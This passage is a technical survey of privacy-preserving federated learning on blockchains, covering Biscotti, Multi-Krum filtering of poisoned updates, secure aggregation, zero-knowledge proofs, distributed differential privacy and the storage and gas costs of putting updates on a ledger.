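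Liu and colleagues mention a defence in which clients join and leave in fixed batches. If hospitals 1 and 2 always take part together, comparing rounds can reveal at most the sum of their two updates. But if either hospital drops out, the round has to go on without both.

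## Checking updates that nobody can read

Masks, encryption and secret sharing hide malicious updates just as well as honest ones. Suppose client 3 in the masking example submits 60 instead of 4. It posts 63 instead of 7, and the two numbers look equally random. The total becomes 74 instead of 18, but nobody can tell from the posted values that anything is wrong, or which client is responsible.

Submitting false updates to damage or steer the shared model is called poisoning. A single client can do this if nobody checks the updates before averaging them. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that one malicious participant who knows the others' updates can make any weighted sum of the updates equal any value it chooses. For example, if nine clients each send 1, the tenth can make the average −5 by sending −59.

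On a plaintext ledger, validators can catch poisoned updates by testing each one or comparing it with the rest. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, explain that privacy conflicts with this checking because privacy methods are meant to make updates indistinguishable, while defences against poisoning rely on the differences between them.

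### Multi-Krum

Many designs compare updates with a rule called Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, or with its extension Multi-Krum. If there are n updates and at most f of them are malicious, Krum gives update i the score

s(i) = Σ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖²

where the sum covers only the n − f − 2 updates closest to uᵢ. Krum selects the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum selects several, often n − f, and averages them.

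Suppose seven clients each send one number, and up to two of the clients may be malicious. Each update's score is then the sum of its squared distances to the three nearest updates.

| Update | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 50 | 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 14 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 29 | 2,741 | 2,891 |

Multi-Krum drops 50 and 51, and the average of the other five updates is 11.2. Without the filter, it would have been 22.4. The two malicious updates are close to each other, but each is scored on its distance to three neighbours, at least two of which are honest updates far from it. The guarantee requires n to be greater than 2f + 2. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, a 2022 paper, gives a variant that tolerates any minority of malicious clients.

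The score has to leave out the distant updates, because two colluders could defeat a score that covered all the other updates. One would send 544 and the other 100, making the average of all seven updates exactly 100. The average of a set of numbers is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them, so the rule would select the second colluder's update.

Multi-Krum can also reject updates from honest clients with unusual data. For example, a hospital that treats a rare disease may send an update far from everyone else's, and the filter would drop it.

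### How Biscotti checks noisy copies

Shayan, Fung and colleagues (2018), in *Biscotti*, tried to use this filter on a blockchain while keeping the updates hidden. They write that a ledger that stores updates directly "trivially leaks information". Their system therefore shows one committee a noisy copy of each update and gives another committee secret shares of the exact update.

Biscotti has no server. A lottery based on the last block's hash picks the two committees, the verifiers and the aggregators, in every round. A participant's chance of selection is proportional to its stake, which in Biscotti is a reputation that it earns by contributing. A round works as follows:

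1. Before training begins, every participant generates a noise vector for each future round. The first block contains commitments to all of them.
2. In each round, a participant computes its update. A verifiable random function, which uses the participant's secret key and the last block's hash, picks several others to supply its noise. Anyone can check the choice afterwards, but nobody else can predict it.
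3. The participant adds their noise to its update and sends the noisy copy to the verifiers, along with commitments to the exact update and to the noise.
4. Each verifier runs Multi-Krum on the noisy copies and signs the commitments of the updates it accepts.
5. If a majority of verifiers sign, the participant splits its exact update into secret shares and sends them to the aggregators.
6. The aggregators add up the shares and reconstruct the sum. They publish a block with the sum, the new model, the commitments and the signatures.

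Each participant's noise comes from others because a participant who chose its own could use it to hide a malicious update. It could commit to an update of 50 and add noise of −40, so that the verifiers would see a harmless-looking 10 while the aggregators still added the 50. The suppliers commit to the noise before training, so they cannot tailor it to a particular update.

### Multiplying commitments to check a sum

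Readers of the ledger never see the individual updates, but they can check that the aggregators added them correctly. They use homomorphic commitments, which combine in the same way as the numbers inside them:

COMM(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) = COMM(u₁) × COMM(u₂) × … × COMM(uₙ)

In a toy version, the commitment to an update u is 2ᵘ modulo 101. Clients with updates of 5, 9 and 4 post 32, 7 and 16. The product of these commitments equals 49 modulo 101, as does 2¹⁸, so a published sum of 18 passes the check. A false sum of 19 would give 98 and fail. With the much larger numbers used in real systems, no existing computer can feasibly recover u from its commitment.

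Verifiers use the same property in step 4. If the update is 9 and the noise is 3, the commitments are 7 and 8. Their product is 56, which equals 2¹² modulo 101, so the noisy copy, 12, is consistent with both commitments.

Biscotti commits to a whole update at once by giving each entry its own base:

COMM(u) = g₀^u[0] × g₁^u[1] × g₂^u[2] × …

The bases all derive from one secret number. Whoever creates the bases has to destroy that number, because someone who kept it could find a false sum that passes the check.

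The commitments in Biscotti contain no random blinding value, so the same update always produces the same commitment. Anyone who can narrow down the possible updates can test each guess against the commitment, as with a plain hash. Shayan and colleagues mention Pedersen commitments as a remedy but did not implement them. A Pedersen commitment to an update u is gᵘhʳ, where g and h are public and r is a secret random number. It hides u perfectly, and Pedersen commitments can still be multiplied to check a sum.

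### Biscotti's results

Shayan and colleagues tested Biscotti by training a simple model with 7,850 weights to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. With 200 honest participants, 100 rounds took 266.7 minutes with Biscotti and 20.8 minutes with ordinary federated learning. They describe Biscotti as 14 times slower, although their figures give about 13. Both systems reached 92% accuracy. Biscotti spent most of its time secret-sharing the updates and adding them up, and Shayan and colleagues acknowledge that it might not scale to models with millions of weights.

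In the poisoning tests, 30% of the participants labelled every 1 as a 7. Ordinary federated learning struggled under this attack, while Biscotti eventually did as well as a system without attackers. With three verifiers, Biscotti needed extra rounds because the attackers often won a majority on the committee and approved one another's updates. With 26 verifiers and 200 participants, it needed no more rounds than ordinary training without an attack.

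These conditions favour Multi-Krum because the participants had equal shares of similar data and the attackers did not adapt to the filter. Shayan and colleagues exclude backdoors, in which a model behaves normally until an input contains a secret trigger.

The noise also has to stay fairly small, because it increases the distances between all the noisy copies, and with too much, malicious updates no longer stand out. Multi-Krum worked when each update had an ε of 2 or more, but failed at 1 or below. That ε covers one noisy copy, so colluding verifiers who see the same participant's updates in many rounds learn more.

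### What Biscotti still exposes

The aggregators add up the exact updates, so the published sum contains no noise. Shayan and colleagues chose this to keep the model accurate, but they show that the sum can reveal what a class of training images looks like. The digit model's gradient has one row for each digit, and the row for 0 is a mixture of the training images in which images of 0 are prominent. The researchers could recover a picture of a typical 0 even from a sum of 35 updates, and an average male or female face from a model that recognises gender.

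An average of many people's faces may be harmless, but in a model that identifies individuals, each class is one person, so its average is a picture of that person. Biscotti therefore provides some input privacy but no output privacy.

The input privacy depends on the committees. Attackers who control a majority of the aggregators can reconstruct the exact updates. Biscotti's default is three aggregators, and attackers with 30% of the stake win at least two of the three places in 21.6% of draws:

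3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

Shayan and colleagues calculate that a committee of 26 reduces the chance to below 1%, and they used that size in the 200-participant run. But the lottery takes place in every round. At 1% per round, the chance of at least one breach in 100 independent rounds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The 1% is an upper limit, because the calculation allows the lottery to pick the same participant twice. If attackers control 60 of 200 equal participants and nobody can hold two seats, their chance of getting a majority is about 0.6% per round, or 43% over 100 rounds. But half the shares are enough to reconstruct an update, so attackers need only 13 of the 26 aggregators, one short of a majority. That raises the risk to about 1.8% per round and 84% over 100 rounds. A breach exposes only the updates that the aggregators received in that round.

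A participant's update can also be exposed if all of its noise suppliers are malicious, because they know the noise and a colluding verifier can subtract it. The large run used five suppliers. With 60 attackers among 200 participants, all five would be malicious in about 0.2% of submissions, so a participant making 100 submissions would have a roughly 19% chance of being exposed at least once. Ten suppliers would reduce that chance to well below 0.1%, and Shayan and colleagues found that using ten adds little delay.

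### Comparing updates under encryption

Designers can calculate the distances or similarities on hidden data, so that nobody sees even a noisy copy. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) builds Multi-Krum into a secure aggregation scheme. Calculating distances this way is harder than adding, because a squared distance requires multiplication. If two secrets are each shared as points on a straight line, multiplying the shares gives points on a parabola, and recovering the result takes three points instead of two. Multi-Krum also compares every pair of updates, so 70 clients require 2,415 distances, each covering every weight in the model.

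Comparing encrypted updates can also leak information about them. ShieldFL splits the decryption key between two servers. To compare a client's gradient with the aggregate from the last round, the first server adds the same random mask to both, and the second server decrypts the masked values. Wu and colleagues point out that the second server can subtract one masked value from the other, which cancels the mask and reveals the difference between the gradient and the aggregate.

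For example, if the client's gradient is 7, the last aggregate is 4 and the mask is 60, the second server sees 67 and 64 and learns that the gradient is 3 larger than the aggregate. If the blockchain publishes the aggregate after every round, the server can look up the 4 and add 3 to get the client's gradient, 7.

Wu and colleagues fix this with a version of CKKS, which can multiply ciphertexts as well as add them. The first server multiplies the encrypted gradients and then masks the products with new random numbers, so the second server never receives two gradients behind the same mask. They say this needs half as many exchanges between the servers as ShieldFL. But the two servers can still decrypt every update if they work together, and a dishonest server can falsify the filtering. A blockchain project would have to find two organisations that its members trust not to collude, which is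 close to the kind of trust it wanted to avoid.

### Proving something about a hidden number

Clients can also check their own updates and prove that they did it correctly. A zero-knowledge proof lets a client convince others that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

In a simple case, client 1 has posted the commitment 32 and wants to prove that it knows the number inside, which is 5. It picks a random number, say 30, and posts 2³⁰ modulo 101, which is 17. It then receives a challenge, say 3, and answers with

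30 + 3 × 5 = 45

Anyone can check that 2⁴⁵ equals 17 × 32³ modulo 101, since both are 41. The answer of 45 does not reveal the 5, because a different random number would have given a different answer. With realistic numbers, a client that did not know the secret would almost certainly fail the check. The client can derive the challenge by hashing the statement and its first message, so nobody has to be online to send it.

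A client can use similar proofs to show that an entry is small. It commits to each binary digit separately, with blinding, and proves that each digit is 0 or 1. Three binary digits, for example, can only represent numbers from 0 to 7. Readers then raise the digit commitments to suitable powers, multiply the results, and check that the product matches the commitment to the entry.

Such limits reduce the damage a client can do. If ten clients must prove that their entries lie between −1 and 1, a malicious client can change the average by at most 0.2, and could not have sent the −59. But it can still push the model slightly in the wrong direction in every round.

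*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) lists other statements that clients can prove, including that they carried out a training step correctly or encrypted their update properly. Designers keep these statements simple because more complicated ones take longer to prove.

Adding proofs to a secure aggregation protocol can also undermine its security argument. According to *Armadillo* (2025), some earlier protocols are claimed to protect privacy against a malicious server, but nobody has proved they still do once clients also validate their inputs. *Armadillo* proves privacy only for a server that follows the rules. It guarantees a correct result if no more than a set fraction of clients are malicious.

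### ByzSFL

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ByzSFL*, have each client prove how much weight its update deserves. A server first calculates a reference gradient g* from a small dataset that everyone trusts. A client with gradient gᵢ then calculates its trust score:

TSᵢ = max(0, (g* · gᵢ) / (‖g*‖ ‖gᵢ‖))

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two gradients point in the same direction. If g* is (3, 4), a client whose gradient is (4, 3) scores 24/25, or 0.96. A client whose gradient is (−3, −4) points in the opposite direction and scores 0.

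The client scales its gradient to the length of g*, multiplies it by the score and encrypts the result with Paillier. It attaches a proof that it did all of this correctly. One server checks the proofs and adds up the ciphertexts. A second server holds the decryption key, decrypts the sum and divides it by the total of the scores.

For a model with 19,000 weights, Fan and colleagues report 38 seconds per round, compared with 3,224 seconds when a server does the scoring under fully homomorphic encryption. RoFL, an earlier system that proves only that an update's size is within a limit, took 122 to 131 seconds. The table gives some of the separate timings.

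| Weights in the model | Encrypt | Create proof | Check two proofs | Size of one encrypted update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 3.3 s | 1.0 s | 0.8 s | 4.4 MB |
| 76,000 | 20.2 s | 3.4 s | 0.7 s | 36.5 MB |
| 304,000 | 76.0 s | 8.4 s | 0.7 s | 127.8 MB |

Each proof is only 803 bytes, however large the model. The small size suits a ledger because many nodes have to store and check each proof. The ciphertexts are much larger. At the same rate, an encrypted update to McMahan and colleagues' digit-recognition network would take about 700 MB.

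The proof times look too short for what the proof should cover. In the largest test, a client took 76 seconds to encrypt its update but only 8 seconds to create the proof, which should also show that it encrypted every entry correctly. Proving a calculation normally takes far longer than doing it, so the timings may leave out the encryption check. Without that check, a client could prove a high score for one update and encrypt another.

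ByzSFL also requires trust, despite its proofs. The server with the decryption key must never obtain an individual ciphertext, so clients could not post their ciphertexts to a public ledger. The same server uses secret random numbers to generate the parameters for the proofs, and it could forge proofs if it kept those numbers.

Fan and colleagues admit that clients can still submit arbitrary updates, but expect these to receive a low score. A careful attacker could avoid a low score, because every client receives g*. It could submit an update with a similarity of 0.9 to g* and still have a component, about 44% as long as the whole update, that points in a harmful direction.

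### Proving that the aggregator filtered correctly

In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026), the aggregator creates the proofs instead. It reads the clients' updates in plaintext, filters them, and proves to everyone else that it followed the rules. Auditors only need these proofs, whereas in AuditFL they have to read every update to catch a dishonest coordinator.

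Each client scales its update to a fixed length and commits to each entry of the result with a Pedersen commitment, which it posts on an append-only board such as a blockchain. It privately sends the aggregator the values and the blinding numbers. The aggregator adds up the scaled updates, measures each one's cosine similarity to the sum, and averages the updates whose similarity reaches a public threshold. Readers of the board can check that the aggregator included every submission posted before the deadline and applied the threshold correctly, but they do not learn which updates it rejected, or how many.

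Multi-Krum would be much harder to prove because it compares every pair of updates and sorts the distances, and a proof must not reveal the order. Lesaignoux and colleagues need only one comparison per client, and avoid square roots and division by comparing squares.

This simpler filter worked well in tests by Lesaignoux and colleagues. Across six attacks and three datasets, its accuracy was on average 2.7 percentage points lower than that of training without an attack. The drop was 4.1 points for Krum, even though Krum was given the true number of attackers, and 1.8 points for their own earlier method, which is impractical to prove. The new filter was weakest against an attack designed to stay close to the honest updates. When 40% of clients used that attack in training on handwritten characters, the filter classified only about 81% of clients correctly.

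The proofs took minutes to create and check, and needed hundreds of megabytes. Each commitment takes about 29 bytes, so a client would post 48 MB of them per round for the digit-recognition network. But the commitments are perfectly hiding, so unlike ciphertexts they cannot become readable later.

The aggregator still sees everything. This arrangement suits clients that trust an organisation to keep their updates private but want to verify its arithmetic.

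### Dishonest data with a valid proof

A proof that a client calculated its update correctly does not show that the training data were genuine. The attackers in Biscotti's tests labelled 1s as 7s and then trained normally, so they could have proved that they carried out every training step correctly. Blanchard and colleagues had already observed that participants cannot check whether someone computed an update on real data.

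A client could commit to its dataset before training, which would stop it from changing the data later but would not ensure that the labels are correct. A hospital's scanner could sign each image, but someone would still have to supply the diagnosis, which could be wrong.

Tests on hidden data have the same weakness. In *ZK-HybridFL* (2026), each node proves its model's loss on private test data without revealing the data or the model's weights. *ZK-HybridFL* argues that private test sets are more diverse than a single public one. But the proof alone does not show that the test examples are representative, or that the node did not also train on them, so a node could choose easy examples and still give a valid proof of a low loss.

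### Paying for updates nobody can see

Rewards create the same conflict as poisoning, because someone has to score each client's contribution in order to pay for it. Sameera and colleagues list 17 reward-driven systems among the blockchain designs they review.

*Democratizing Federated Learning with Blockchain and Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to measure a client's contribution. Leave-one-out scoring compares the shared model with a version trained without the client. The Shapley value averages the client's effect over every possible group of the others. Both usually need a central authority and a test dataset, and the Shapley value also needs a lot of computation. With ten clients, there are 1,024 possible groups to test, including the empty one.

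Under secure aggregation, leave-one-out scoring would require a second sum that omits the client being scored, and anyone could subtract it from the full sum to recover that client's update. The clients could compute the scores under encryption instead, but this would add the same overhead as encrypted filtering.

Witt and colleagues propose paying clients based on how well their labels agree. Each client uses its trained model to label a public set of test images, posts a blinded hash of the labels, and later reveals the labels. A smart contract pairs clients at random, rewards them when their labels for the same image agree, and deducts when their labels for different images agree. A client that labels everything "7" agrees with its partner equally often in both cases, so it earns nothing on average.

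This method does not need the updates, but clients have to reveal their labels on the chain to get paid. Labels disclose much less than a gradient, though they may still help with membership inference. Witt and colleagues also mention a version in which clients report rounded model parameters, which would put a coarser form of the updates back on the ledger. They have not yet implemented their proposal.

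Onobhayedo and Oamen (2025), in *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale*, ask how to pay clients fairly when secure aggregation hides their updates. Equal pay rewards clients that do no work. If clients are scored individually, they can resubmit an old update or split one update among several fake accounts. The paper describes an attack that makes useless updates look valuable, earning the attacker two to three times the normal reward while reducing accuracy by 20–40%.

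They suggest scoring the aggregate by how far it moves the model in a new direction, though this proposal, too, is only a design. If earlier rounds have already moved the model along (1, 0), only the (0, 4) part of an aggregate of (3, 4) is new. Splitting an update among fake accounts doesn't change the aggregate, so it doesn't raise the score. However, the score does not show which client in the group did the useful work. Random noise would also score well if novelty were the only criterion, because in a model with many weights it is almost always nearly perpendicular to all earlier updates.

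Biscotti gives the same amount of stake to everyone whose update enters the sum, so it needs only the verifiers' decision to accept or reject each update, not a detailed score. But a participant might earn stake without training by resubmitting the average from the last round. Anyone can read that average on the ledger, and it is probably close enough to the honest updates to pass Multi-Krum.

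## Combining hidden aggregation with noise, and what it costs on a ledger

Biscotti's noise protects only the copies that the verifiers see, so the published sum is exact. Encryption and masking also leave the sum unprotected. Local noise protects it but greatly reduces accuracy.

Secure aggregation and noise make up for each other's weaknesses. If secure aggregation hides every individual update, each client can add just a little noise, because the combined noise is enough to protect the sum.

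### Splitting the noise among the clients

This combination is called distributed differential privacy. Jiang, Wang and Chen (2022), in *Taming Client Dropout and Improving Efficiency for Distributed Differential Privacy*, describe the basic version. The system first calculates the noise variance σ² that the sum needs. Each of the n clients then clips its update, adds noise with variance σ²/n, and masks the result before sending it. The variances of independent noise values add up, so the sum contains noise with variance

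n × σ²/n = σ²

Suppose 100 clients clip their updates to length 1, and the sum needs noise with a standard deviation of 10, which is a variance of 100. Each client adds noise with a variance of 1, so the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as with central noise. With local noise, where each client adds the full amount, it would be 1. Clients can also add their shares of the noise before encrypting their updates under a threshold scheme.

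Combining hidden aggregation with noise does not automatically reduce the noise each client must add. In *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation*, Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine (2026) have each client add Laplace noise for local differential privacy and then split the noisy gradient among several servers. They report much higher accuracy than with local noise alone. But secret sharing doesn't change the sum, so any accuracy gain has to come from adding less noise per client.

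A client's share of the noise is too small to protect its update if the masks fail. In the example, that share is only as large as the clipping length, so without the masks ε would be 5.3 for one round and 98 for 100 rounds (with δ = 0.00001). On a ledger, the masked updates remain available to anyone who later finds a way to remove the masks. Local noise would still protect the clients in that case.

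### Noise in reserve for dropouts and colluders

If 20 of the 100 clients drop out, their noise is missing from the sum. If 30 clients collude, they can subtract their own updates and noise, so only the other clients' noise offers protection. In the worst case, both happen and all the dropouts are honest, so the noise of only 50 clients still protects the honest clients' updates.

| Situation | Clients whose noise counts | Standard deviation in the sum | ε after 100 rounds | Variance each client needs to add |
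|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone submits and nobody colludes | 100 | 10 | 5.3 | 1 |
| 20 drop out | 80 | 8.9 | 6.0 | 1.25 |
| 30 collude | 70 | 8.4 | 6.4 | 1.43 |
| 20 drop out and 30 others collude | 50 | 7.1 | 7.8 | 2 |

The ε values assume that each client adds a variance of only 1. The last column gives the variance that would keep ε at 5.3. For d dropouts and c colluders, it is

σ²/(n − d − c)

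To prepare for the worst case, each client therefore has to double the variance of its noise. If everyone then submits and nobody colludes, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.14, which is 41% more than necessary but a seventh of what local noise would leave.

No fixed reserve of extra noise works if an attacker controls nearly all the clients. *Collusion Resistant Federated Learning with Oblivious Distributed Differential Privacy* (2022) describes an attack in which all but one of the clients collude, and reports that it succeeds against earlier protocols. The paper's protocol keeps clients from knowing the noise they contribute, so they cannot subtract it. The paper tests the protocol in simulations with 5,000 participants, but the protocol does not handle dropouts, so it suits hospitals or banks better than phones.

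Gilbert would avoid the problem of fake clients by using local noise instead of secure aggregation, with each client adding more noise as the group grows. But the amount of noise is considered right if known reconstruction attacks fail, which is a weaker standard than a small ε.

### Adding too much and removing the excess

Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of dropouts by simulating 100 clients whose availability followed records from real phones, with 16 selected for each round. Training on small photographs was supposed to use a total ε of 6. The noise missing from clients that dropped out raised it to 8.6 after 150 rounds on one dataset and 7.9 after 300 rounds on another.

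Stopping when the budget ran out reduced accuracy by 19–29% compared with training without noise. Planning for half the clients to drop out worked well on the first dataset but reduced accuracy by 16% on the second. An untrusted server also can't safely add the missing noise afterwards, because it would already have seen the sum without that noise, as would every reader if the sum were on a ledger.

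Jiang and colleagues instead have each client add extra noise in separate pieces and remove the pieces that turn out to be unnecessary. In the example above, each client could add one piece with a variance of 1 and another with a variance of 0.25. If all 100 clients submit, they reveal the random seeds for their second pieces, and anyone can regenerate that noise and subtract it. If 20 drop out, the other 80 keep both pieces secret, and their noise has a total variance of 80 × 1.25 = 100. Each client needs more pieces to handle dropout counts between 0 and 20.

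A seed takes about 20 bytes regardless of the model's size, so this method adds little to a ledger. But nobody can make a seed secret again after posting it. If the clients remove noise for a list of 100 survivors and the network then switches to a competing block that lists only 80, the sum will have too little noise. The clients therefore have to wait until the list is final before they post seeds, as they do before revealing masks.

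Adding the noise takes little time. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, secure aggregation took 86–91% of training time. They sped up training by up to 2.4 times by splitting the model into chunks and processing several at once.

### Why the noise has to be in whole numbers

Masking works with whole numbers modulo R, but ordinary Gaussian noise has a fractional part. Suppose client 1 in the masking example has an update of 5 and adds noise of 0.37. Without the personal mask, the other masks raise this to 24.37. The masks hide only the whole-number part, so a reader can't recover the 5 but can see the .37, which is the fractional part of the noise.

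Rounding each noisy update before masking would remove the fraction, but the usual privacy proof would no longer apply, because it covers a sum of Gaussian values and the sum of separately rounded values has a slightly different distribution. Designers therefore round the updates first and add noise from a distribution that produces only whole numbers. If clients 1, 2 and 3 add noise of 1, −2 and 2 to their updates of 5, 9 and 4, they post 25, 85 and 9 after masking. These add up to 119, or 19 modulo 100, which is the true sum of 18 plus noise of 1.

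Wei and colleagues list several systems that use such distributions. The discrete Gaussian is a bell curve restricted to whole numbers. Skellam noise is the difference between two random counts. The sum of independent Skellam values is also a Skellam value, which makes it easy to calculate how much noise remains after dropouts. The sum of discrete Gaussian values is only approximately a discrete Gaussian, so its proof needs a small correction.

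Rounding can also make an update longer than the clipping length. In a model with a million weights, rounding each entry by up to half a unit can add up to 500 units to the length. If the clipping length is 1,000 units, the sensitivity could rise by half. On a finer scale, where the clipping length is 32,768 units, it could rise by only 1.5%. R then has to be large enough to hold both the sum and its noise on that scale, because a total that wraps around would be badly wrong.

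### Several aggregators that may misbehave

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (January 2026) replaces the server with several aggregators. Some may be Byzantine, meaning that they behave arbitrarily, for example by lying or ceasing to respond, and messages may take arbitrarily long to arrive. The protocol has no ledger, and it avoids consensus because that would require more communication.

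Each client sends its aggregator

h = g + A·s + e

where g is the clipped update, e is the client's share of the noise, and A·s is a mask. The client picks s, a short list of secret numbers, and multiplies it by a public table A to get a mask as long as the update. For example, if A is (3, 7), secrets of 9 and 5 give masks of (27, 63) and (15, 35). The masks add up to (42, 98), which is A times 14, so anyone who knows only the sum of the secrets can remove the sum of the masks. In the tests, s had between 410 and 710 entries for an update of 25,000. Clients secret-share s instead of a full-length mask, which saves a lot of data.

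A round works as follows:

1. A public function of the round number divides the clients into separate groups, one for each aggregator.
2. Each client sends its masked update to its group's aggregator, along with a share of s encrypted for each aggregator.
3. The aggregator picks a fixed number ρ of updates, favouring clients it has included least often.
4. The other aggregators add up their shares for those ρ clients and return the totals, which allow it to unmask the group's sum.
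5. The aggregators exchange their groups' sums, check them against commitments, and average them.

Each client adds noise with variance σ²/ρ, so every group's sum contains the full σ².

A dishonest aggregator might request two sums that differ by one client and subtract them to isolate that client's update. Suppose there are ten aggregators, at most three are dishonest, and unmasking a sum takes seven shares. Unmasking both sums would then take 14 shares. The three dishonest aggregators could supply six by answering both requests, but the seven honest ones each answer only once, so the total would be at most 13.

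The noise also depends on how often a client takes part. With ten aggregators and the settings from the paper's timing tests (1,000 clients, of which 249 may crash, and ρ = 32), the formula gives a limit of about 53 inclusions per client in 100 rounds. Planning for 53 instead of 100 reduces the standard deviation of the noise by 27%. But adding noise to each group separately is less efficient than adding it to one total: averaging seven groups leaves about 2.6 times as much noise as a single sum over the same clients would need.

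Tests on handwritten digits and small photographs used models with 26,000 and 550,000 weights. The protocol was more accurate than an earlier system with distributed noise when ε was small, although accuracy fell as the designers allowed for more dishonest aggregators. The method for including slow clients helped most when fast clients held only half of the image classes, raising accuracy on digits from about 50% to 98%, but that test used a single aggregator and no noise.

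The protocol assumes that clients may crash but otherwise follow the rules. Its formula adds no extra noise to allow for collusion, so if eight of the 32 clients in a group pooled what they knew, only three-quarters of the planned noise variance would protect the others.

### Secure hardware with client audits

In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) point out that a dishonest server can fill a round with fake clients, which reduces the noise that protects the real ones. Instead of relying on clients to add the noise, they use a trusted execution environment (secure hardware) on the server, which sums the updates and adds the noise before anything leaves it.

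The noise is generated with DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader), a method in which noise from later rounds partly cancels noise from earlier ones, reducing the total. The privacy guarantee does not depend on choosing clients secretly at random, which would be useful on a ledger, where signed submissions reveal who took part. But the hardware must track earlier noise and how often each client has participated.

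A dishonest server could restart the hardware with an old record. Suppose the noise is z₁ in round 1 and z₂ − ½z₁ in round 2. The server repeats round 2 many times with fake clients that all submit zeros, so each result contains only noise. Because z₂ is fresh each time, it averages out over the results, which reveals z₁. The server then subtracts z₁ from the first round's result.

To prevent this, a random group of clients checks the record in each round, and the hardware completes the aggregation only if they approve. The server cannot choose the auditors, so a forged record passes only if the random draw happens to select the server's own fake clients. Takagi and Hasegawa give 10⁻⁸ as an example of this probability. They report that audits add a small, constant amount of work for each client.

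They considered having all clients agree on the record but found this too demanding for large groups of phones. Ten hospitals with a shared ledger already agree on a record and could use it to store the hardware's state. Takagi and Hasegawa note that CCF, the confidential ledger described earlier, can keep its record consistent even if most nodes are malicious, but may be unable to continue if most nodes crash. Both systems depend on the security of the processor.

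### Blockchain systems that combine techniques

Privacy research on blockchain-based federated learning has focused most on noise. Sameera and colleagues count 19 papers on differential privacy, 14 on homomorphic encryption and five on secure multiparty computation, although their tables differ slightly on the differential privacy count. One likely reason is that a client can add noise on its own, while secure aggregation requires several coordinated messages and a plan for clients that drop out.

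They list another nine papers as hybrids. Only four of these use noise:

- **Biscotti** leaves the noise out of the published sum.
- **A system for industrial data** uses noise for one learning method, encryption for another, and both for a third.
- **A system for detecting attacks on industrial devices** combines noise with multiparty computation on a permissioned chain.
- **Sun and colleagues** use noise, homomorphic encryption and Shamir's secret sharing together. This is a separate system from their BCP design.

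The last of these is the fullest combination in the survey. Its clients encrypt their updates, the system checks the updates for poisoning, and secret sharing protects the aggregation. A blockchain built with Hyperledger Fabric records each change to the shared model. Sameera and colleagues say that the system defends against collusion and fake accounts. They don't give its ε or say how much noise the clients hold in reserve, so readers can't tell how strong its output privacy is.

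Other blockchain designs use either noise or hidden aggregation, but not both. In *A Differentially Private Blockchain-Based Approach for Vertical Federated Learning* (Tran, Zachariah and Chari, 2024), a smart contract combines features from clients that hold different information about the same people. The clients add noise locally because the features are stored on the chain. *Voltran* (2024) moves aggregation into secure hardware to avoid either posting plaintext or losing accuracy to noise.

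"Hybrid" can also mean that different clients use different techniques. In *A Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Method for Heterogeneous Clients* (Negoya, Cui and colleagues, 2025), powerful clients encrypt their updates while weaker ones add noise. Encrypting every update gave the lowest error in the paper's tests but took longer. No client gets both protections by default. The encrypted group's sum contains no noise, and the server decrypts it, so those clients have to trust the server not to decrypt their individual updates as well.

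### How much data a project would put on the ledger

Suppose 50 clients train a model with one million weights for 100 rounds, which produces 5,000 updates. The table shows how much space they would take up on each copy of the ledger.

| Format | One update | All 5,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext, 32 bits per entry | 4 MB | 20 GB |
| Paillier, one entry per ciphertext | 768 MB | 3.8 TB |
| CKKS, packed | 60 MB | 300 GB |
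| Masked whole numbers, 24 bits per entry | 3 MB | 15 GB |
| Hash, with the file off-chain | 32 bytes | 160 KB |

Masked updates are smaller than plaintext ones because the clients round each entry before masking it. In this example, they round to 16 bits and use 24 bits for the masked entry, which leaves enough room for the sum of 50 entries and its noise. Noise doesn't make an update longer, so the full combination also takes up 15 GB, plus a small amount for keys, shares and seeds.

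Packing would reduce a Paillier update to about 8 MB, but at the speed Li and colleagues measured for *SenseCrypt*, encrypting it would still take more than an hour.

The CKKS figure assumes 60 bytes per entry, as in the 16-client test with smudging noise described earlier. If all 50 clients also post their partial decryptions, these add 150 GB. With the smaller CKKS settings that Negoya and colleagues used, an update would take about 30 MB. But those settings leave 60 bits for each encrypted value, which is too few to hold even the recommended smudging noise.

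Each of 50 organisations on a permissioned chain could easily store 15 or 20 GB, and storing 450 GB would be inconvenient but possible. Unpacked Paillier would require nearly 4 TB on every node for a fairly small model.

### What Ethereum would charge

Ethereum charges for computation and storage in units called gas. According to CoinLab's *Ethereum gas fees explained* (2026), writing 32 bytes to a new slot in a contract's storage uses 22,100 gas. On 26 November 2026, the median price of gas was 0.062 gwei per unit (a gwei is a billionth of an ether), and one ether cost $1,692. Writing one slot therefore cost about $0.0023.

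At that price, storing all 5,000 updates in a contract would cost about:

- $1.4 million in plaintext
- $278 million with unpacked Paillier
- $22 million with packed CKKS, or $33 million with the partial decryptions
- $1.1 million as masked numbers
- $12 as hashes

Each hash also needs a transaction, which costs at least 21,000 gas and brings the total for hashes to about $23. If clients post hashes for all four steps of double masking, the total is about $90. Gas prices can change quickly, and at 10 gwei the $23 total would rise to about $3,600.

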